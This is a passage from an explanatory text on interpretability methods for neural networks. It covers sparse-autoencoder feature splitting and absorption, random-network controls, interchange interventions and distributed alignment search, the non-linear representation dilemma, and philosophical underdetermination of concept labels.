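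In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". If the two kinds of token were equally common and each feature matched its kind perfectly, each feature would have a purity of 1 for "starts with L" but a coverage of only 0.5. To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the best feature alone, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding the second feature clearly raised F1 for "L" but made little difference for "N".

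Chanin and colleagues do not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because the narrower features are still easy to identify and a separate feature for capital letters is more useful for some purposes. This is a good defence of the features as tools, and the union of the narrower features' extensions still gives the original extension. But the splitting weakens the claim that the network has one unit for the concept. The network is the same whether a researcher trains a small dictionary or a large one, so the number of features for base64 must depend partly on the dictionary.

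### Absorption

Absorption is worse because the general feature still appears to cover the whole concept. One of the Gemma Scope autoencoders has a feature that seems to stand for "starts with S" and reaches an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on the token "short", although the probe classifies this token correctly and the model can spell it. A feature for variants of the word "short" is active instead.

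Chanin and colleagues show that the sparsity penalty causes this whenever one concept's extension lies inside another's. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, "starts with S" contributes (1, 0) to the activations, and "short" contributes a further (0, 1). The word "sun" then has the activations (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). Two dictionaries, each with decoder directions of length 1, can rebuild both words perfectly:

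| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Activations on "sun" | Activations on "short" | Sum for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| With absorption | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty, so training favours it. Its "short" feature includes part of the direction for "starts with S". Its general feature can stay inactive on "short" by using the encoder weights (1, −1), which give a score of 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". A Top-K rule with K = 1 also favours the second dictionary, because the first could not rebuild "short" with only one active feature.

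Chanin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on data with four artificial features, and it learned all four perfectly when they occurred independently. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5 per cent of inputs, occurred only with another, present in 25 per cent. The unit for the more common feature became inactive whenever both were present. Its purity was still 1, but its coverage fell to 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

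The language model shows the same pattern. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe for S as the main S feature's was. But on the word "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Setting it to zero also reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than setting any other feature to zero did.

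Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and it was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases in which the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature has by far the largest effect.

The set of inputs that activate the general feature is therefore closer to "starts with S, except for certain words" than to "starts with S". Adding the inputs that activate the absorbing features would recover the missing words, but a researcher can find those features only by already knowing which inputs belong to the concept. Someone who looks only at inputs that activate the general feature will not see the gap. A feature for harmful requests could have the same kind of gap, and anyone using it to detect such requests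 would learn about the exceptions only when it missed one.

### Different features from the same network

If autoencoders recovered the network's own features, separate training runs should find the same features. Early evidence suggested that they did. *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that autoencoders trained on different language models learned mostly similar features, more similar to one another than to the neurons of their own model. The comparison with neurons was a weak test, because single neurons were already known to be hard to interpret.

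Later work found much less agreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and Barez and colleagues list instability across random starting values among the method's known failures. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. According to Chanin and colleagues, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into components such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". So a feature that seems basic in one dictionary may be a combination of features in another.

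Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the training loss levels off early, while the decoder directions are still close to their random starting values. They suspect that small adjustments to these directions are enough for a good reconstruction. If so, this might also help explain why runs differ, since nothing would force two runs towards the same directions.

The network may have more features than the dictionary has room for, so two runs could each find real but different features. A missing feature would then be no evidence that the network lacks the concept. Even so, a match in a single run would be only weak evidence that the concept has its own unit in the network. It shows that a boundary around the concept exists in activation space, which a probe could also have shown.

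### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features look interpretable even when the network has learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and in another they used the weights from before training. They trained Top-K autoencoders on each version and had a language model describe 100 features per autoencoder. The score was the AUC of a language model using the description to distinguish tokens that activated the feature from tokens that did not.

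In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Another control replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and its scores were close to chance. The test can therefore distinguish structure from noise, but it often cannot distinguish structure the network learned from structure already in the text. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

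In random versions of the largest model, one feature was active on the word "tasks" and another on "small". A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and its later layers preserve much of the pattern. If x = Dz, where z lists which few things are present, then Wx = (WD)z for any matrix W, so the result combines the same few things in new directions. The feature for "tasks" may therefore have a definite extension, the set of occurrences of that word, but the concept comes from the input and not from training, as material advantage did in Allen's chess network.

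Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, while in random networks the activations stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Only trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and had accurate descriptions. These features are the best candidates for learned concepts, but an average score doesn't separate them from the single-word features. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, and they mention that in chess-playing networks, where useful concepts don't correspond to single tokens, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

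### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the decoder directions could move only about 37 degrees from their random starting values. The features scored 0.88 on average for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after ordinary training. In a related design, the reconstruction explained 79 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent after ordinary training.

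This result is limited evidence about extensions, because training could still adjust the encoder, which determines the activation sets. A more relevant version fixed the encoder weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. Interpretability fell sharply, and only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. Learning the encoder evidently produces activation sets that are easier to describe.

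A test with labelled concepts showed a smaller difference between ordinary training and a random encoder. For each concept, such as a profession or a programming language, Korznikov and colleagues chose the feature whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on that feature alone. The probe's accuracy was 0.70 with ordinary training and 0.65 with a random encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any concept by chance. An accuracy of 0.70 is also low for a feature that is supposed to have the concept's extension.

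### Newer designs

Several newer designs change how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. BatchTopK keeps the highest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activations on its own. This should protect general features from absorption, since a small dictionary has no room for all the narrow features.

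Korznikov and colleagues tested these designs on artificial data whose features they knew. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time, and each autoencoder matched the data in number of features and sparsity. The features were equally common in one dataset and varied widely in frequency in the other, as they seem to in real networks. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

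| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When features occurred at varied frequencies, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, so they could not have been ranked by reconstruction alone. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. We can therefore infer very little from the absence of a matching feature when a concept is rare.

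The near-perfect result for Top-K shows that recovery is possible, at least when every feature is equally common. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to the strict limit on active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Recovery is much easier when features are less crowded. In artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five present at a time, Heap and colleagues found that even standard ReLU autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly if λ was in the right range. Nobody knows how crowded the features of a real language model are. Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial features that occurred independently, so their test could not reveal absorption or whether the Matryoshka design prevents it.

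Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. They suggest requiring new designs to beat the versions with random parts by a wide margin. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* compared seven designs on real language models, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Average sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased in all seven, including Matryoshka.

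## Intervening on the network to see whether a representation is used

A unit can match a concept perfectly even if the network doesn't use that unit, for instance because all its outgoing weights are zero. Huang and colleagues distinguish between information that a model encodes and information that it uses. The difference matters when editing a model, because changing neurons that only encode a concept has no effect on what the model does.

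To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers change the unit's value while the network runs. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they set the value to zero or some other constant. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the feature for "short", the model's preference for the letter S dropped. An ablation that has little or no effect is harder to interpret, because other units may serve the same function, as the many airplane channels in ResNet might.

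An interchange intervention is more specific. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the unit's value. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, the base, and replaces the unit's value with the recorded one. If the unit carries some variable, such as the year a sentence mentions, the output should change as though only that variable had been set to its value in the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the output matches this prediction.

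### Neurons with good descriptions

Huang and colleagues illustrate the test with the prompt "The year after Y is". Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to years. The base prompt uses 2023 and the source prompt uses 2000. If the neuron carries the year, replacing its value in the base run with its value from the source run should make the model produce 2001. If the model still produces 2024, the neuron did not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

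Huang and colleagues ran tasks on six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals. About 80,000 (27 per cent) of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues concern one of these. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve, such as completing "The capital of Canada is" or converting miles to kilometres. They filled each template with at least 30 different words or numbers and drew 256 random pairs of base and source inputs.

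They also swapped many neurons at once to make an effect more likely. They ranked neurons by how confidently the descriptions linked them to the concept, then swapped the top 1 per cent, the top 6 per cent and so on up to all of them. For comparison, they swapped random groups of the same size, and groups whose activations correlated most strongly with the relevant words in the test inputs.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as the random ones. On numbers, they did better than random but far worse than the neurons chosen by correlation. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. Swapping all the neurons worked on every task, so the concepts did have an effect somewhere. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80 per cent of the effect,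 but in GPT-2 XL that 20 per cent is still about 1,280 neurons.

The comparison with correlated neurons is slightly biased against the descriptions, because that method selected neurons using the same words as the test. The comparison with random neurons does not have this problem, and it is stronger evidence against the descriptions, because someone who used them to decide which neurons to edit would usually do no better than by choosing at random.

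The result is weaker evidence about extensions, however, because base and source both came from inside the concept. A neuron that is equally active on every location, and inactive on everything else, has exactly the extension of "location". But its value would be the same for "Canada" and "France", so swapping it would change nothing and the model would still answer "Ottawa". To pass, neurons have to encode which location the sentence mentions, and a description such as "locations" does not imply that they do. A test of the extension would pair a location with something that is not one. Huang and colleagues' general method allows such pairs, with "college" replacing the year, for example, but in these experiments they filled the templates only with instances of the concept.

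### A variable that no single neuron carries

Neurons may also fail because the network uses a combination of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only when both are 1. Its two neurons compute

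h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the neurons hold the two inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | yes |

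With a threshold of 0.5, the first neuron is active exactly when x₁ is 1, and the second exactly when x₂ is 1. By the standards of the earlier sections, each neuron matches a concept perfectly, with an F1 of 1. Ablation also suggests that both neurons matter, since setting either to zero makes the network output no for every input. But because the result is the same for both neurons, it doesn't show which neuron represents which input.

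Now suppose we swap the first neuron, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If this neuron carried x₁, the network should behave as if both inputs were 1 and output yes. But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output is no. The first neuron's value depends on x₂ as well as x₁, which we couldn't see when the threshold reduced that value to on or off.

Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates:

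y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂.

Apart from rounding, y₁ equals x₁ and y₂ equals x₂. Swapping y₁ for the same base and source changes the coordinates from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating them forward again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers yes. Every other swap of y₁ or y₂ also works, because it results in a state that some real input produces. The failed swap of the first neuron resulted in (0.60, 0.94), a state that no input produces.

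The average makes this failure easy to miss. Swapping the first neuron gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, an IIA of 0.94. But the right answer is no for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that always answered no would score 0.75. An IIA therefore has to be compared with a baseline, just as a probe's accuracy does.

### Learning the rotation

In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to learn it. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that might describe what the network does, including its intermediate variables, and chooses how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. The method then rotates a layer's activations, replaces a variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, rotates the result back and lets the network finish. Gradient descent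 adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the network's outputs after these swaps agree with the algorithm's.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as leaving some coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable. A learned coordinate such as y₁ is a unit in the broad sense and has its own activation set. Unlike a probe, the method finds such a coordinate through the effects of changing it.

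Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. One natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. For this algorithm, a learned rotation reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third. In the first layer, a search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, and the arrangement of whole neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. A rival algorithm that stores the first object until the final step scored about 0.5 in every layer. These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so the perfect score is somewhat inflated, but its lead over the whole-neuron scores is still large.

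Geiger and colleagues also ran a stricter check on the same network. A subspace that seems to represent "the first two objects are equal" might only store the two objects themselves, since replacing both with objects from another input also replaces whether they are equal. The researchers therefore looked for a second rotation that would isolate the first object within the subspace. It scored only 0.51, so the subspace appears to represent the relation itself.

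A BERT model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another failed this check. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In layer 9, a set of 256 rotated coordinates passed the intervention test perfectly for the relation "the first word entails the second". But those coordinates could be split into two parts, one representing each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The extension of "entails" is a set of pairs of words, and layer 9 seems to represent the pair before the network has computed whether it belongs to that set. A layer can therefore have a perfect IIA for a concept that the network computes only later.

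### Testing concepts as symbols

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, combined ablation with probes to test the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. Fodor held that things in the world fall under concepts, that complex concepts are built from simpler ones, and that concepts act as causes and effects in thought.

The test images belonged to 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges, so the extension of "dax" is the intersection of the extensions of three simpler concepts. Lovering and Pavlick used five image networks, three of them pretrained on other images, and trained linear classifiers on the networks' final activations to recognise the classes and the simpler concepts.

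| Criterion | What the test requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Predicted classes follow the defining properties of the picture | Passed, with about 98% correct |
| Token of a type | A probe for a simple concept works in classes it was not trained on | Passed, with about 75% after training on one class per concept and more after training on several |
| Modular | Removing one simple concept leaves the others detectable | Largely passed, with more variation after training on one class per concept |
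| Causal | Removing a simple concept stops the system from using it to tell classes apart | Failed by all five networks |

The pretrained networks did worse on the first test when colour was misleading. When 99 per cent of the training images in each class had the same colour, accuracy on images where colour no longer matched the class fell to about 75 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for chance.

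To remove a concept, Lovering and Pavlick found the most important direction separating its instances and eliminated the variation in activations along it. After they did this for layout, the probes for layout performed near chance, but the classifier for the 18 classes still distinguished layouts far better than chance. Repeating the removal made that classifier worse on every concept, including those that were supposed to be unaffected.

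One explanation is that the probes and the class predictor rely on different parts of the activations. The networks might store "dax" as a separate symbol alongside "oval" and "horizontal". Lovering and Pavlick found mixed evidence that earlier layers build the classes from the simpler concepts. Classes became recognisable only after their components did, and the overall error rates were close to what we would expect if the classes were built this way. But the probes and the class predictor made mistakes on different images until the final layer.

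The failure may also come from the method of removal, as Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge. Flattening one direction leaves any other copy of the information intact. The class predictor was itself a linear classifier trained on the networks' outputs, so this test compares two classifiers that people attached to a network. It therefore provides little evidence about what a pretrained network uses when it performs its original task.

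### Perfect alignments with untrained networks

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, allows any reversible function, and a non-linear one might find variables that rotations miss. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some reversible function aligns the two so that every interchange intervention has the predicted effect. If any reversible function is allowed, passing the test is therefore no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

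The assumptions are fairly weak. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activations that leads to it. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task.

Since no two inputs share a state, the map can in effect look up which input a state came from, and so what value each of the algorithm's variables should have. A swap then produces a combination of coordinates that may not correspond to any input. The map can send this combination to any unused state, including one that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The match with the algorithm then comes from the map, and the network only turns the chosen state into an output.

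This resembles Searle's claim that his wall runs Wordstar, except that here the alignment must also predict the effects of interventions on the network. That requirement alone does not rule out any arbitrary maps, although it seemed a natural way to exclude them.

Sutter and colleagues also found that gradient descent can learn such maps. In the task with two equalities, rotations worked well in early layers but much worse in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. A non-linear map worked almost perfectly in every layer. Even when the network had random weights and could not do the task, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 0.8 in the first layer.

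The language models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also aligned it, though less well, with the two smallest models after full training, which never learned the task. The theorem does not cover networks that fail at the task, so these results go beyond it.

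Even a non-linear map failed to learn an alignment for the algorithm that stores the first of four objects, and the IIA stayed near 0.5. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small, since the object's identity seemed to be present in the activations.

### Replies to the triviality result

The obvious remedy is to go back to rotations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. The known examples of non-linear representation come from small recurrent networks and, more doubtfully, from a model trained on the board game Othello. The restriction to rotations still allows variables that need several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, because a rotation can set aside several coordinates for one variable. Sutter and colleagues, however,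 see strong evidence in the literature that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Interventions cannot easily settle the disagreement, because a search limited to rotations will not find a non-linear variable and an unlimited search will find one everywhere.

Rotations can also give misleading results. When Geiger and colleagues applied their method to random networks, it failed in small ones, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had itself partly learned the task. A random network with the same architecture is therefore a useful control, as random labels are for a probe.

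Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that a map learned from some of them will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others, IIA was low. Testing on new kinds of input is the most promising way to separate real alignments from invented ones. Ordinary held-out data would not have been enough, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. Sutter and colleagues leave open why they did.

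Changes during training provide weaker evidence. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly before, during and after this change, while the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This suggests that the linear map may be more trustworthy, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally.

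The search for one unit per concept faces another difficulty. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is. That also requires assigning each variable to its own block of coordinates. Distributed alignment search includes such an assignment, and with a rotation each coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons. But an unrestricted map allows a coordinate to depend on all the neurons in a layer in any way, so saying that a variable is "in" that coordinate gives very little information about where it is in the network.

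### When two interpretations are equivalent

Even among reasonable maps, several algorithms may fit the same network. According to Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that the relation is many-to-many, so one algorithm can also fit many circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out a task. Sun and Toneva therefore ask only whether two networks share an interpretation, which can be answered without saying what the interpretation is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

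Nobody can list every implementation, so they generate some. They alter components of a network that play no part in the task, on the assumption that this leaves the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a variant of the first network has representations more like those of another variant of the first network or like those of a variant of the second. Two sets of representations count as similar if a linear transformation can turn each into the other with little error. The check also runs in the opposite direction. If p is the share of comparisons in which the variant from the same network is the closer one, then

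congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|.

If the variants of the two networks are indistinguishable, p is about 0.5 and the congruity is about 1. If a network's own variants are always closer, p is 1 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each into 100 different transformers. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so it also reflects how closely related two algorithms are.

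Sun and Toneva then tested pretrained models on completing sentences about two people. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters was equivalent to one with 2.8 billion, so a researcher could study the smaller one first. However, the 160-million and 410-million Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

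Their theory also explains where the result of Sutter and colleagues fits in. They prove an upper bound of the form

distance between interpretations ≤ spread of the implementations + distance between representations + error terms.

The spread is the sum, over the two interpretations, of the greatest distance between any two networks that count as implementing that interpretation. If only a narrow class of maps is allowed, few networks qualify, the spread is small, and similar representations are good evidence of a shared interpretation. If every map is allowed, as in the triviality theorem, almost any network implements almost any algorithm, so the spread is as large as possible and the bound gives no useful information.

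The method requires a researcher to know which components matter for the task, and earlier work had identified them for the sentences about two people. It also doesn't show what the shared variables stand for. Two networks could be perfectly congruent even if, in both, the neuron labeled "smoke" responded to heat and the neuron labeled "heat" responded to smoke.

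## What agreement on examples leaves undecided

Examples cannot distinguish two concepts that apply to the same examples. Räz uses this to object to Network Dissection, concept activation vectors, and feature visualisation, in which a person interprets an image that an algorithm generated to activate a unit strongly. In all three methods, someone specifies or recognises a concept from a small part of its extension. Räz argues that this part underdetermines the concept's meaning, and that the methods are therefore unreliable.

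His standard for possessing a concept is easy to meet, since it requires certain abilities but no consciousness or other mental states. The difficulty would therefore remain under a stricter standard. But the argument shows only that the methods can identify the wrong concept, not how often they do.

### Rival concepts that fit the same data

Suppose there are N possible inputs and a researcher has tested n of them. Each untested input may or may not fall under the concept, so the number of sets that agree with the test is

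2^(N − n).

If the researcher has tested 990 of 1,000 inputs, 1,024 sets of inputs still fit the results. Most of them don't match anything people would call a concept, but a few may be serious candidates for the extension.

Räz gives the example of a unit that seems to respond to airplanes but may instead respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. An earlier version of the paper, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz 2022), describes the alternative as a tube with wings. Freiesleben gives a similar example for concept activation vectors. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a dataset, a vector trained to find them may represent "orange" instead.

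New pictures could separate these rival concepts. A picture of a cruise missile would separate "airplane" from "tube with wings", and a picture of a pumpkin would separate "basketball" from "orange". An experimenter would have to invent a creature with only one of the two organs to separate Bealer's "creature with kidneys" from "creature with a heart". No example can separate "equilateral triangle" from "equiangular triangle".

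### Quine's indeterminacy of reference

Räz treats the airplane as an example of a problem from Quine's *Word and Object*. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language who notices that its speakers accept the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present, and so translates it as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't settle which of these the word means, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to the other two. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to know which expression means "the same". Quine argued that changing the translation of that expression can compensate for changing the translation of "gavagai".

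According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine thought that practical linguists choose "rabbit" because they follow a maxim of expecting a short expression to refer to an enduring, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. He insisted that the choice has no objective basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarises him as concluding that nothing can ever settle which object a speaker is referring to.

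Not everyone accepts this. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, mentions counterexamples proposed by Evans and Fodor, and attempts by Wright and others to repair the argument. He also notes that nobody had described the rival interpretations in detail, and works them out for fragments of English.

Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are different things, so the two terms have different extensions. But every picture that shows one also shows the other, so their reference sets of pictures are the same. Outlines don't help either, because the parts together cover the same pixels as the rabbit. A photograph of a missile can help distinguish "airplane" from "tube with wings", but no photograph can distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part".

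Quine's ambiguity is also less harmful for most work on networks. Someone predicting which pictures will activate a unit will make the same predictions from either description of the rabbit, but will get some predictions wrong if they confuse airplanes with winged tubes.

The linguist's maxim is a greater concern, because a linguist who follows it assumes that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits. People who label units make a similar assumption about a network, with less reason, because training may not have required the network to divide the world into the same objects as we do.

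### The best label from a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to inferring that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. The true hypothesis may be one that nobody has considered, in which case the chosen hypothesis is only the best of a bad lot. Räz applies this objection to Network Dissection because its list of labels is fixed and may lack the right one. Broden, for example, has no label for vertical rails.

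If the best label has an IoU of only 0.05, the researcher can see that the list lacks a good description. A high score is more misleading when it depends on a coincidence in the data. For example, an orange detector could score highly for "basketball" if basketballs were the only orange things in the dataset.

People can also look at the activating regions themselves, without a list. Räz points out that they then have to decide what a region shows, so they again have to choose between an airplane and a tube. He thinks a version of the same objection applies to feature visualisation, because the algorithm may stop at an image that is better than similar images but not the best overall.

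Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that much early research with probes looked for the categories of traditional language processing, such as parts of speech, although there was no particular reason to think these were the most important features in a language model. Sparse autoencoders only postpone the choice of labels, because someone still has to name each feature afterwards.

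### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this kind of ambiguity in practice in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer for a special token that summarises the input, and treated each number as a neuron.

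The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. The top sentences from the novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or bag. Each dataset suggested a clear label for the neuron, but the labels were unrelated.

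To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences, each from a single dataset. A list contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a weighted sum of all the neurons with random weights), or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a list came from but not whether its sentences were random.

| Type of list | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
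|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. The sample appears to be small, because the counts for the separate datasets add up to only 25 lists for neurons. The definition of a pattern was also loose, since three sentences out of ten were enough to count as one. One annotator found nearly three times as many patterns per list as another.

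Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among a neuron's strongest activations is no evidence that the neuron has a special role. We would expect this from the theory of Godfrey and colleagues, because no activation function acts on each of these 768 numbers separately.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main explanations besides annotator error. First, the datasets occupy such different regions of activation space that a linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. A researcher using one dataset sees only the part of the neuron's activation set that falls within that dataset. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours with a common subject, even if the direction as a whole is unrelated to that subject.

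They tested the second explanation with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a direction's top sentences resembled one another's nearest neighbours. The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are very low. The results are better evidence that clustering contributes to the patterns than that it is their main source, as the paper claims.

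Taking the top ten sentences from each dataset also means using a different threshold for each. In 62 per cent of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of a neuron's activations on the two sets of ten sentences did not overlap. In these cases, a single threshold could include all ten sentences from one dataset and none from the other. Some of the conflicting labels may therefore describe sentences that a single threshold could separate.

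Some patterns did hold across the datasets. For 915 words, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of a neuron's activations to the highest. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed one in all four datasets, compared with about 0.5 per cent expected if the four sets of results were independent. So some neurons do track something general, but far fewer than one would conclude from any single dataset.

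### How later studies read the result

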